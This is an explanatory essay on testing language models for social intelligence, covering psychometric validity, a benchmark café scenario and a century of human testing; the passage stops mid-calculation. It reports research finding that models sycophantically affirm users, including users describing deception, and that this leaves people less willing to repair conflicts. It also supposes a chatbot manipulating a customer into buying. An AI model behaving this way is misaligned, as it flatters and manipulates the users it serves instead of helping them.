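# Measuring social intelligence in language models

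## What it means to test a social ability

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and to act wisely when dealing with them. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since 1920, when Edward Thorndike described it as a distinct kind of intelligence. Researchers now give similar tests to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do so because people use the models as companions, counsellors and tutors, and companies use them to answer customers. The Pew Research Center found that 12% of US teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. Anyone choosing a model for a counselling service would like a score that shows which one handles people well. Judging whether a score does that requires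 some ideas from psychological testing, which an everyday scene can introduce.

### One scene, three tests

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test for language models, includes a meeting between two former colleagues. Alex left their tech company three years ago to start a business, which has just closed a large round of funding. Jamie stayed, rose to middle management and now faces a reorganisation. Over coffee, Jamie brings up Alex's funding, then mentions that three people have left his department and nobody is replacing them. Alex speaks next, after Jamie adds that he has worked three weekends in a row and was answering emails at two in the morning the other day.

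Recognizing what Jamie feels and deciding what Alex should say take different abilities. The psychologist Daniel Goleman calls the ability to read people social awareness, and the ability to act on what one reads social facility. Alex might see that Jamie is wondering whether he chose badly, and still give him a speech about the courage it takes to found a company. A speaker who has noticed nothing can also offer a kind stock phrase that happens to suit the moment.

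The easiest way to test someone on this scene is a multiple-choice question about feelings. A test-writer describes the café, asks what Jamie most probably feels, and offers four options: jealousy, doubt about his own choices, relief, or contempt for Alex. The writer marks one option as correct, and a computer scores the answers. In their description of the scene, Wang and colleagues tell the model that Jamie isn't jealous but is quietly re-examining his own situation. Including that sentence would turn the question into a reading exercise, but a writer who leaves it out has to defend the claim that doubt is right and jealousy wrong.

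A second format, which psychologists call a situational judgement test, covers replies rather than feelings. The test-taker reads a scenario and picks a response from a list, as in *QEPro*, a test of emotional intelligence for French managers. Here Alex could offer Jamie a job on the spot, ask how he is coping with the hours, advise him to quit, or change the subject. This is closer to testing action, but it only tests whether someone can recognise a good reply, since a test-taker who would never have thought of that reply can still choose it from the list.

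In the third format, the test-taker plays Alex and writes whatever Alex says, and somebody grades the result. The conversation may run to many turns, but Wang and colleagues stop after one. Two anonymous models each write Alex's thoughts and then his words and actions, and at least three people decide which version is better, or whether both are good or both poor. The team converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. They chose this design because multiple-choice questions leave out the situation in which people actually have to respond. They spent $132,400 on recruiting and training annotators, and cost was one reason they kept to single turns. With only one turn, graders also can't see how Jamie would have reacted to the reply.

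### What gives a score its meaning

Nobody can observe social intelligence directly. It is a *construct*, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Test developers choose tasks and scoring rules to stand in for the construct, and this choice is called *operationalisation*. The feelings question, the list of replies and the graded conversation are three operationalisations of social intelligence, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. Developers therefore need to show that their test measures the construct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what their developers intended.

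Much of that evidence, where it exists, consists of correlations. A *correlation coefficient*, written *r*, describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together in a perfect straight line). If 25 models take both the feelings test and the conversation test, each model's score on each test can be expressed as a distance above or below that test's average, in standard deviations. Multiplying each model's two distances and averaging the 25 products gives *r*. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that goes along with variation in the other, so an *r* of .5 means 25 per cent and an *r* of .1 means 1 per cent. However, correlation isn't affected by a constant difference between scores. If one grader always gives Alex's replies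 two points fewer than another grader does, their scores still correlate perfectly.

*Reliability* is consistency. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a person who takes a second, equivalent test should get about the same score. A model that labels Jamie doubtful on one run and jealous on the next, or changes its answer when the test-writer reorders the options, gives unreliable scores. Unreliability also hides real relationships, because the expected correlation between two tests cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two tests with reliabilities of .5 will correlate at about .5 at best, even if they measure the same thing.

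A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Validity concerns what the score means, and under the professional standards that Shepard (2016) quotes, evidence and theory have to support a particular interpretation of the score for a particular use. The feelings question might be valid for comparing how well models recognise emotions but not for choosing a counsellor. On this view, the traditional "kinds" of validity are kinds of evidence for one overall judgement.

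*Content validity* depends on whether the items fairly represent the whole area of interest. A test with only scenes about cafés and uneven careers would leave out grief, family quarrels and dealings with strangers. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their scenes from combinations of six features, including how many people are present and whether their interests conflict. This breadth mattered because models' rankings in scenes of conflict did not predict their rankings in romantic scenes well.

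*Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same construct agree. If the multiple-choice question and a written explanation of Jamie's feelings both measure social awareness, they should put models in roughly the same order. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place convergent validity on a continuum with reliability. Agreement between two methods is reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different.

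*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a test measures something distinct from other constructs. If the café test ranked models just as a mathematics exam does, the simplest explanation would be that both measure general ability. A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other constructs, and Campbell and Fiske's classic example is the early tests of social intelligence.

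They also show that two multiple-choice tests may correlate because both reward skill at multiple choice, an effect they call *method variance*. In their invented example, two different traits correlate at .51 when the same method measures both, and at .22 when the methods differ. To separate trait from method, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. In the café example, the researcher could test social awareness and mathematics, each once by multiple choice and once by written answer. The two awareness scores should then correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the mathematics score from the same format.

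*Criterion validity* is evidence that scores predict something outside the test. Here, that would mean showing that models with high café scores leave real people in Jamie's position better able to deal with their situation. It is hard to find an outcome worth predicting. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test failed to predict that rating, the rating might be wrong rather than the test. Jamie's own rating of the conversation has a similar weakness, because he may give high marks to whoever flatters him.

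### Best effort and ordinary conduct

Tired and pleased about the funding, Alex may know exactly what to say and still not say it. Psychologists distinguish *maximal performance*, what people can do when they try their hardest, from *typical performance*, what they usually do. Sternberg, Wong and Kreisel (2021), in *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence*, list the conditions for a test of maximal performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept that they should make their best effort, and the test is short enough for them to keep it up. Measures of typical performance are mostly questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Sternberg and colleagues report that the two kinds of score have correlated minimally, if at all, for wisdom and emotional intelligence.

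The distinction is harder to apply to language models, since it is unclear what effort means for them. Still, a model instructed to give the most socially skilled reply it can is in something like an exam, while its everyday replies to users are its typical conduct. To learn about that conduct, researchers need to observe how a model replies to someone like Jamie, because its own description is a poor guide. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had each model respond 30 times to 300 items about its own behaviour. The answers yielded five traits, such as guardedness and verbosity, each with very high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of at least .93). But when people rated a sample of the models' writing, the average correlation between self-description and human rating was .09. The human ratings were noisy, but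 that noise would still have allowed correlations of .55 to .78. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it far more guarded.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that is asked what a person with a mistaken belief will think and cannot answer in the format the test requires. The same model may give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one, in which case it failed because of the format.

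### Language models as test-takers and graders

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Since the picking usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers. In a text-only test, the model can't see a face or hear a voice. When Jamie shrugs in the café, the model receives the word "shrugs", so the scene's author has already identified the gesture for it.

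The instructions and question that a model receives are its *prompt*, and small changes in the prompt can change its score. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces and rewordings to well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning while keeping the correct answers the same. Average performance fell by as much as 21%, and a single such change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), however, reports that leading models got 97–99% on the entrance exam for US law schools with each of several prompts. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the law-exam researchers varied the instructions around the questions, while the commercial models in *Brittlebench* lost most from damage to the words of the questions. One of those models, GPT-5, was also running with minimal reasoning, and models that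 score near 100% have little room to vary. Neither study used social questions, so a careful tester would give each model the café scene in several wordings.

Training shapes a model's manner as well as its knowledge. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, its developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Models can become too agreeable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with such a model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Yet users preferred the agreeable models, according to Stanford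 University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much of this *sycophancy* comes from preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to the preference data, whereas *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that it arises mainly in earlier stages of training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes a middle position, finding that people do prefer slightly more validating replies on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. For the café test, the origin of sycophancy matters less than its effect. If Alex simply agrees with all of Jamie's complaints, graders may like the reply, but their approval is weak evidence that it was wise.

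Replies can also be graded by a *judge model*, which receives the scene, the reply and instructions, and returns a score or a preference. This costs a small fraction of what human annotators do. The reliability of judge models seems to depend on the task. On 152 comparisons from *Social Arena*, a human annotator matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time, while four judge models matched it 43–45% of the time. Judge models have done much better at rating defined qualities. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), a judge model's ratings of clinicians' communication correlated at .76 with the human consensus. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports agreement between judge models and clinically trained experts on emotional-support replies, with a kappa of .63 to .72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures measure different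 things, and a judge model that separates good replies from poor ones fairly well may still often fail to pick the better of two decent replies.

Contreras also found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at .53 with judge models' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings. The difference rests on one test with 25 models, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. But if it holds, judge models apply some of the same standards for a good reply as the models they grade, and adding more judges would not reveal this. A tester who uses a model to grade other models' replies to Jamie still needs people to grade a sample of them.

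## How psychologists have defined social intelligence

The American educational psychologist Edward L. Thorndike gave social intelligence its standard definition in "Intelligence and Its Uses", a January 1920 article in Harper's Magazine. Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000), in *Social Intelligence*, credit him with coining the phrase, but *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (2024) traces it to John Dewey in 1909 and to Lull in 1911, who thought children should learn to comprehend social situations. Thorndike's contribution was to treat social intelligence as a distinct kind of intelligence, used for dealing with people, alongside abstract intelligence for ideas and mechanical intelligence for objects. He wrote that someone could have much of one kind and little of another, so the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence.

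Thorndike defined social intelligence as being able to "understand and manage" other people, adults and children alike, and to deal with them wisely. Weis and Süß (2005) write in *Social Intelligence* that no later definition is broader and that most researchers still start from this one.

Thorndike doubted that standard tests could measure social intelligence. He wrote that it was easy to see in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms, but that it "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory". To show it, a person needs other people to respond to, time to adapt to them, and the use of face, voice and gesture. A text-only test that stops after one reply offers little of this.

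Researchers who work on language models sometimes credit Edward Thorndike's work on social intelligence to his son, Robert L. Thorndike. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, list Edward's 1920 article under Robert's initials, though Robert was nine years old when it came out. Ye and colleagues cite a 1937 paper by Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein for the definition, which they give as the ability to understand and manage people, leaving out "wisely". Robert credited the three-way division to his father at the start of an article on one of the tests. Readers who confuse the two men will miss a disagreement between them, because Robert studied tests of social intelligence in the 1930s and helped to gather the early evidence against them.

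### Understanding, managing and acting wisely

Thorndike's definition includes understanding people, managing them and acting wisely, and each needs a different test. In the café scene, Alex *understands* Jamie if his beliefs about Jamie are correct. To check that, a tester needs to know what Jamie feels, but Alex doesn't have to speak to him. *Managing* Jamie means influencing what he does or how the meeting goes, so Jamie must be able to react, and the tester must know what Alex was trying to bring about. To decide whether Alex acted *wisely*, the tester must also judge whether it was a good thing to try.

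Many people are good at one part of social intelligence and poor at another. Someone who can tell what others are feeling but freezes when it is her turn to speak would do well on a multiple-choice test about feelings and badly in a graded conversation. Whether she counts as socially intelligent depends partly on why she freezes. If she can't think of anything suitable to say, she lacks a skill. If she knows what to say but anxiety stops her, she has the ability and isn't using it, which is the gap between maximal performance (what she can do) and typical performance (what she usually does). Under some definitions, though, the anxiety itself would count against her. Marlowe (1986) included social anxiety among the components of social intelligence, as Kang, Day and Meara (2005) report in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*.

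The opposite case is a charming man who reads people badly. He is warm to everybody, and most of his conversations go well because most people like warmth. Under Thorndike's definition, his poor understanding counts against him, but a tester who grades only his conversations might never notice it. Marlowe's wording is stricter on this point. *PerSo* (2026), a test of language models in persuasion, summarises it as understanding people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, including one's own, and acting appropriately *on that understanding*, so a kind remark that suits the moment by chance doesn't count. To detect the man's poor understanding, a tester has to include scenes in which his usual manner is a mistake, such as one where a friend wants a straight answer rather than a compliment. Tests of language models need such scenes too, because models can produce sympathetic phrases on any subject.

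### What "wisely" adds

A skilled manipulator is harder to classify. Suppose Alex sees that Jamie doubts his choices, and wants to hire him cheaply. Alex encourages Jamie to talk about his lost weekends, gravely agrees that management will probably cut his job next, and then offers him a post at two-thirds of his salary if he accepts today. Jamie accepts. Alex read Jamie accurately and got what he wanted from him, so he does very well on understanding and managing people. If he still falls short of social intelligence, it can only be because he didn't act wisely.

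On one reading, acting wisely means serving one's own interests well over the long run. By that standard, Alex was unwise if Jamie later learns what the job is worth, leaves, and warns their old colleagues, but wise if Jamie never finds out. On a moral reading, Alex also has to give proper weight to what is good for Jamie. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines wisdom in roughly this way, as using one's abilities for a common good. To score the scene on the moral reading, a tester needs some view of how Alex ought to treat a friend, and people from different backgrounds may disagree about that.

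Thorndike didn't settle whether social intelligence includes moral qualities. His examples lean towards effectiveness, since success in a salesroom means getting customers to buy. Several later psychologists explicitly included moral qualities, so a manipulator would score lower by their definitions. In the lists that Kang and colleagues collected, Greenspan (1989) includes moral judgement, Marlowe includes a prosocial attitude, and Kosmitzki and John (1993) include being warm and caring.

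Kang and colleagues point out that calling something an intelligence implies that it doesn't reflect interest or motivation. A mathematician who commits fraud with his skills can still be good at mathematics. If a social intelligence score includes concern for others, a low score could mean that someone can't handle people well or that he doesn't care to, and these call for different remedies. It seems better to score separately whether Alex achieved his aim and how Jamie fared as a result.

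*PerSo* places persuasion under "behavioural intelligence", the half of social intelligence that concerns action. Persuasion is close to what Thorndike called managing people. If a language model working as a shop's chatbot talks a hesitant customer into buying an expensive warranty, it has managed that customer well. But a measure of persuasion alone won't show whether it acted wisely, because that depends on whether the customer needed the warranty.

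### Narrower definitions

Most of Thorndike's successors kept only part of his definition. Fred Moss, a psychologist at George Washington University, was mainly interested in conduct. The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported that he had given a "social intelligence test" to George Washington's 1,200 students to find out which were "good mixers" and would "get along in the world". Two years later, in the Scientific American article *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, Moss and his colleague Thelma Hunt analysed the scores of 7,000 people and defined social intelligence as "the ability to get along with others".

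Defining social intelligence as getting along with others is simple, but it gives odd results. A manipulator gets along with everyone until someone finds him out. A manager who confronts a bully may be doing the wisest thing available, even though the two then get along less well. The definition also favours flattery, so the sycophantic models that users preferred in Cheng and colleagues' experiments would score highly.

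Moss and Hunt tested social intelligence without observing how people got along with others. The short form of their test includes remembering names and faces and picking the best ending to a joke. Weis and Süß think the test depends less on socially intelligent behaviour than on understanding particular social settings.

Other psychologists defined social intelligence as understanding people, and left out how someone behaves toward them. Wedeck (1947) defined it as judging people's feelings, moods and motivation correctly. O'Sullivan, Guilford and deMille (1965) added thoughts, intentions and attitudes to a similar list. These definitions are easier to turn into tests, because a question about what someone feels can in principle have a correct answer. But they count a perceptive person who freezes in social situations as socially intelligent, along with a perceptive manipulator.

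Philip Vernon (1933) defined social intelligence to include both understanding people and dealing with them: knowledge of social matters, insight into the moods or personality traits of strangers, and the ability to get along with others and be at ease in society. Alex has known Jamie for years and can compare Jamie's shrug today with how he used to talk. A language model has no information about either man before the prompt, so its task is nearer to the insight into strangers that Vernon described. Being at ease is a further requirement, since someone can handle a party well and be miserable throughout.

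Weis and Süß say that only Thorndike's and Vernon's definitions specify both parts. That seems too strong, since Marlowe's 1986 definition seems to specify both as well. PerSo's developers find the same two parts in Thorndike, Marlowe and Daniel Goleman. Many developers of tests for language models now use Goleman's version, which divides social intelligence into social awareness and social facility.

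### A separate intelligence or a use of the general one

David Wechsler, who created the most widely used intelligence tests for adults, disagreed with how Thorndike had divided intelligence. In the 1958 edition of his book on measuring adult intelligence, he described social intelligence as just general intelligence applied to social situations. One of his own subtests, Picture Arrangement, required people to arrange cartoon panels into a story, often one about people. Wechsler accepted that this drew on an understanding of social situations, but he didn't think it took a separate ability.

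Some very intelligent people are socially inept, but this doesn't refute Wechsler's view, because they may have had little interest in other people and so little practice. It would be harder to explain on his view why people with the same general intelligence, interest and social experience still differed consistently in how well they understood others. Such differences would support Thorndike, but they are hard to demonstrate because nobody has a good measure of a lifetime's social experience.

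J. P. Guilford took the opposite view from Wechsler and split intelligence into far more pieces than Thorndike had. His model of 1967 classifies every mental task in three ways. The *operation* is what the mind does: cognition (recognising or understanding something), memory, divergent production (thinking of many possible answers), convergent production (working out the one right answer) or evaluation. The *content* is the material, which can be figural, symbolic, semantic or behavioural. The *product* is the form of the result: a unit, a class, a relation, a system, a transformation or an implication. Every combination is supposed to be a distinct ability, which gives

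5 operations × 4 contents × 6 products = 120 abilities.

Social intelligence is the part with behavioural content, so it consists of 5 × 6 = 30 abilities.

Guilford's colleagues wrote tests for some of the combinations. To measure cognition of behavioural classes, they showed people three facial expressions and asked which of four others belonged with them. To measure cognition of behavioural transformations, they showed people a remark that one person makes to another and asked which pair of people would give it a different meaning. "You're late again" is a complaint when a manager says it to an employee, but may be a joke between old friends.

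The label "behavioural" is misleading because it refers to the test material, which is other people's behaviour, and a test-taker can handle that material without doing anything social. O'Sullivan and her colleagues recognised that their tests measured cognitive skills. Divergent production comes closer to action. Hendricks, Guilford and Hoepfner (1969) described abilities such as keeping up a sequence of interactions with another person and performing an act that bears on what someone else is doing. Weis and Süß report that nobody took this creative side much further. Since Guilford's group concentrated on two of the five operations, they worked on at most 12 of the 30 abilities. Multiplying the categories together gives a list of what social intelligence might include, but it doesn't show that people have 30 separate abilities.

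Weis and Süß later proposed a more modest model with four cognitive abilities: social understanding, social memory, social perception and social creativity. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* describes a version with five, which replaces social understanding with social reasoning and social knowledge. The paper adds social interaction as a sixth ability for artificial agents, which restores some of the social behavior that the cognitive lists leave out.

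Howard Gardner argued on different grounds that social intelligence is separate from other abilities. His *Frames of Mind* (1983) describes several independent intelligences, including *interpersonal* intelligence, the capacity to notice differences between other people, especially in their moods, temperaments, motivations and intentions, and *intrapersonal* intelligence, which covers knowledge of oneself. Gardner relied less on correlations between test scores than on other signs of independence, such as brain injuries that damage one capacity and spare the rest, and people with an exceptional talent in a single area. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story*, he and Sternberg made the study of understanding others respectable again in the 1980s. His kind of evidence doesn't transfer easily to language models because they have no brain injuries or childhood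 to study, although researchers can disable parts of a model and see which abilities suffer.

Unlike Gardner's pair of intelligences, Thorndike's definition covers understanding other people but not oneself. Marlowe included self-understanding in his definition. This matters in the café example, because Alex may misjudge how he sounds to Jamie if he doesn't notice how much he enjoys talking about his funding.

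### Knowledge instead of ability

All these psychologists assumed that social intelligence is an ability, which some people have more of than others. Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom rejected that assumption in 1987. They later explained that "intelligence" can mean either the ability to learn and reason, as in an IQ test, or a body of information, as in the Central Intelligence Agency. They took the second meaning and redefined social intelligence as a person's knowledge about the social world.

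Some of this knowledge is declarative, or knowing that something is so, such as knowing that people often worry about their own jobs when colleagues leave and aren't replaced. Some is procedural, or knowing how to do something, such as how to raise the subject without frightening Jamie. *Social Intelligence* (2019), a review of a century of research, says that people use both kinds in their social dealings, especially when pursuing important life tasks.

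Those tasks are why Cantor and Kihlstrom didn't want to rank people. A woman caring for a father with dementia and a man running for mayor both need a great deal of social knowledge, but little of it is the same. A test might show which of them knows more about winning over a crowd, but it wouldn't show how well the woman's knowledge helps her care for her father. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social* reports that, on this view, someone's social intelligence can be judged high or low only from that person's own standpoint. A psychologist would therefore ask what someone knows and how it helps with what they are trying to do, rather than add up correct answers.

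A leaderboard of language models assumes that Cantor and Kihlstrom's caution about ranking is wrong, or at least that it doesn't apply to models. It may not apply, because a model has no life of its own to manage in the relevant sense, and its users and developers supply the tasks. For a fixed task, such as supporting people after a bereavement, comparing models makes sense even if one knows a great deal and another reasons well from less. A single ranking for all social purposes is harder to defend. In *Social Arena*, models' rankings shifted between kinds of scene, which gives some support to the caution.

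### Emotional intelligence, theory of mind and sociability

Peter Salovey and John Mayer described emotional intelligence as a part of social intelligence when they introduced their theory in 1990. In the definition that Ye and colleagues quote, it is the ability to monitor one's own and others' feelings, tell them apart, and use that information to guide one's thinking and actions. This definition doesn't cover much of social intelligence. For example, Alex should know, without having to notice any feelings, that a middle manager can't discuss a confidential reorganisation in a public café.

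Some emotional intelligence also falls outside social intelligence. Someone who calms her nerves alone before an exam is managing an emotion but not interacting with anyone. Kang and colleagues conclude that the two constructs overlap, which fits these cases better than calling one a subset of the other.

Calming someone else belongs to both. Kang and colleagues break it into steps: choosing a strategy (such as soothing talk), carrying it out, watching whether it works, and switching to another if it doesn't. A test that ends after one reply can cover only the first two steps.

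*Theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and emotions to oneself and others, is also narrower than social intelligence. Someone can use it to form a belief about what Jamie thinks or feels and still not know how to respond. Wang and colleagues call it a prerequisite for meaningful social engagement. They divide it into seven categories, including what people perceive, what they know and what they mean when they don't speak literally, and they treat choosing and carrying out suitable behaviour as a separate capability. The example of the charmer suggests that "prerequisite" is a little strong for easy encounters, where people can manage largely by habit and good manners. The claim is more plausible for difficult scenes, where the usual phrases do harm.

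Unlike the psychologists, Wang and colleagues also count staying in character as part of social intelligence. They argue that people keep a consistent manner and point of view without trying, while a language model playing a character may drift into sounding like someone else. Models therefore need to be tested for a consistency that psychologists could take for granted in people.

*Sociability* is a personality trait, a liking for company, and it is easy to mistake for a skill. Moss's search for "good mixers" confused the two. Someone who goes to every party may bore the other guests, and someone who avoids parties may be the person friends call when something goes wrong. Questionnaires make the confusion worse. Kang and colleagues found that self-report measures of emotional intelligence overlap with measures of personality, partly because some theories of emotional intelligence include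 traits such as zeal and persistence. A statement like "I enjoy meeting new people" has the same weakness as a measure of social intelligence. A chatbot trained to sound cheerful may well agree with it, even if it handles social situations badly.

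## What a century of tests on people found

Edward Thorndike thought social intelligence was separate from abstract intelligence, while Wechsler thought it was general intelligence applied to people. Test scores can help decide between these views. If Thorndike was right, scores on different tests of social intelligence should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on ordinary intelligence tests. When psychologists began checking this in the 1920s, they found that the social intelligence scores correlated more strongly with ordinary intelligence scores than with one another.

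### The George Washington test

Much of the early evidence came from the test that Fred Moss used to look for "good mixers" at George Washington University. He had already tried it on several thousand people by October 1925, The Harvard Crimson reported. The later, shorter version has five parts:

- *Judgment in Social Situations*: choose the best way to handle a social problem.
- *Memory for Names and Faces*: study some photographs, then pick them out of a larger set.
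- *Observation of Human Behavior*: mark statements about how people behave as true or false.
- *Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words*: read a remark and choose which of four emotions or states of mind it expresses.
- *Sense of Humor*: choose the best ending for a joke.

The fourth part could easily include Jamie's remark that three people have left his department and nobody is replacing them. According to Seidel's *Social Intelligence and Auditory Intelligence* (2007), an earlier version also had a part on facial expressions, but the test's developers dropped it. After that, only the memory task used pictures, and everything else was reading.

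In 1928 Thelma Hunt, who worked on the test with Moss, compared people's total scores with their scores on the university's Mental Alertness Test, an early IQ scale, and found a correlation of .54. Broom found .60 in the same year, and later studies found correlations of up to .70 with tests of verbal intelligence. These correlations are stronger than they look because the social test had a reliability of about .80, which limits its correlation with an equally reliable verbal test to about .80.

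A positive correlation doesn't by itself count against a test of social intelligence, because scores on most mental tests rise and fall together to some extent. The high correlations were a problem for the George Washington test because it also lacked agreement with other measures of social intelligence. Weis and Süß found no evidence of such agreement, and as early as 1936, Robert Thorndike mentioned critics of the test's low correlation with other tests.

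Thorndike examined the problem with *factor analysis*, which uses the correlations among many tests to work out how few underlying dimensions, or *factors*, could account for them. Each test has a *loading* on each factor, a number that shows how closely its scores follow that factor. If social and abstract intelligence were separate, the social subtests should have loaded mainly on one factor and the abstract subtests on another. Thorndike found no such division. Kang and colleagues list his 1937 paper with Saul Stein among several early studies in which tests of social intelligence correlated highly with academic tests and poorly with each other. By 1954 Anne Anastasi, an authority on psychological testing, doubted that the George Washington test measured anything that tests of verbal intelligence didn't already cover.

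### Tests with fewer words

In the 1960s, Guilford's group tried to solve the problem by using as few words as possible. Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille wrote 23 tests with photographs, cartoons, drawings and recorded sounds. In *Missing Cartoons*, people fill a gap in a comic strip with one of four panels. In *Picture Exchange*, they change the meaning of a story told in photographs by swapping one photograph for another. Only one of the six tests the group published relied on written remarks.

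The recordings worked less well. In one test, actors spoke neutral phrases such as "mother" or "I did it" in different tones, and people chose the drawn face that expressed the same feeling. Its internal consistency was only .26. O'Sullivan and Guilford concluded that it mainly measured how well people understood the drawings rather than the voices.

O'Sullivan and her colleagues gave 229 high school students their 23 tests, along with 24 established tests of other abilities. They reported the six social factors that Guilford's theory predicted (O'Sullivan later remembered five) and found no substantial correlations with general intelligence. These results were much better than any obtained with the George Washington test. But critics objected to Guilford's method of factor analysis, Procrustes rotation, in which the researcher specifies the desired pattern of factors in advance and then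 rotates the factors to match it as closely as possible. A good match is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than one found without fitting the factors to a target.

Later researchers got mixed results with the same tests. Probst (1982) found them independent of academic intelligence, but didn't find one common social factor across different types of assessment. Shanley, Walker and Foley (1971) found substantial correlations with academic intelligence, especially verbal. Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton (1991) gave people four of Guilford's tests, a vocabulary test from Wechsler's adult scale, and a questionnaire about their own social skills. Guilford's tests loaded on the same factor as vocabulary and had almost no correlation with the questionnaire.

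This shows that using pictures instead of words isn't enough to remove verbal ability from the scores. Someone can work out which panel completes a comic strip by putting the story into words. The picture tests may still have been right about who was skilled, since people may misjudge themselves.

### Questions, interviews and questionnaires

Two studies from around 1980 reached opposite conclusions, probably because they measured social intelligence differently. Keating (1978) compared three written tests of social intelligence with three tests of academic intelligence. One of the social tests, the Chapin Social Insight Test, describes 25 social situations and offers four explanations or solutions for each. Keating found that the social tests correlated no more strongly with each other than with the academic tests, and that they were no better at predicting how well people functioned socially.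 The last finding depends on a questionable outcome measure, which Weis and Süß describe as reports by peers and Kang and colleagues describe as a maturity index from a personality questionnaire.

Ford and Tisak (1983) instead interviewed each participant and had judges rate how effectively they spoke, how well their answers fitted the questions, and whether their gestures and other nonverbal behaviour were appropriate. They also collected ratings of social skill from the participants and from others. This time, the social measures correlated more strongly with each other than with academic ones and formed a separate factor. They explained 18% of the variation in interview performance, compared with 13% for academic tests.

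The gap of five percentage points isn't large, and the study has a more serious weakness. Ford and Tisak measured academic intelligence with tests that had right answers, but social intelligence mostly with ratings. Kang and colleagues point out that the difference in methods alone might have separated the two groups of scores.

Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward (1984) had people play a doctor interviewing a patient. Few measures of their performance correlated substantially with academic intelligence, and some correlations were negative, so people with higher academic scores tended to do worse on those measures. This clearly separates interviewing skill from academic intelligence, but perhaps too much, since Weis and Süß argue that a real form of intelligence should correlate at least slightly positively with the academic kind. Interviewing skill may also depend on habits that don't carry over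 to, say, comforting a friend.

Stricker and Rock (1990) used one set of video scenes to measure both understanding and action. The videos showed an employee talking to a superior, and participants replied aloud as the superior, then described the situation in writing. The written descriptions correlated at .30 with verbal intelligence. Correlations among the study's social measures ranged from −.08 to .37, so the measures did not agree closely even with realistic scenes.

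Questionnaires are easy to separate from intelligence tests, but the reason may have little to do with social intelligence. Brown and Anthony (1990) collected intelligence test scores, along with self-ratings and peer ratings of social behaviour and personality. They found separate factors for academic intelligence, peer ratings and self-ratings, so the ratings grouped by who gave them rather than by what was being rated. A study that compared only the self-ratings with the intelligence tests might have mistaken this effect for evidence of a separate social ability.

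### Separating an ability from its test format

Campbell and Fiske's *multitrait-multimethod design*, which crosses abilities with test formats, addresses exactly this problem. Suppose that a few hundred people take a written test and a picture test of social understanding, and a written test and a picture test of academic reasoning. The invented results might look like this:

| | Social, written | Academic, written | Social, pictures | Academic, pictures |
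|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social, written** | – | | | |
| **Academic, written** | .55 | – | | |
| **Social, pictures** | .30 | .24 | – | |
| **Academic, pictures** | .20 | .64 | .48 | – |

When the same ability is tested in two formats, the two academic tests correlate at .64, which is good convergent evidence, but the two social tests correlate at only .30.

Tests that share neither ability nor format correlate at .20 (written social with pictured academic) and .24 (written academic with pictured social). The two social tests correlate slightly more strongly, at .30, so they seem to have something social in common.

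Finally, the researcher compares .30 with the correlations between different abilities tested in the same format, which are much higher, at .55 for the written tests and .48 for the picture tests. A person's written social score predicts her written reasoning score better than it predicts her score on the other social test. The social tests therefore fail by Campbell and Fiske's standards. A researcher who had used only written tests would have seen only the .55 correlation.

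Later researchers estimate this with *confirmatory factor analysis*. They treat each score as a mixture of an ability, a format and random error, and they state in advance which tests should reflect which factors. Say the written social test loads .5 on social ability and .7 on the written format, the written academic test loads .8 on academic ability and .5 on the written format, and the two abilities correlate at .5. The correlation between the two written tests is then

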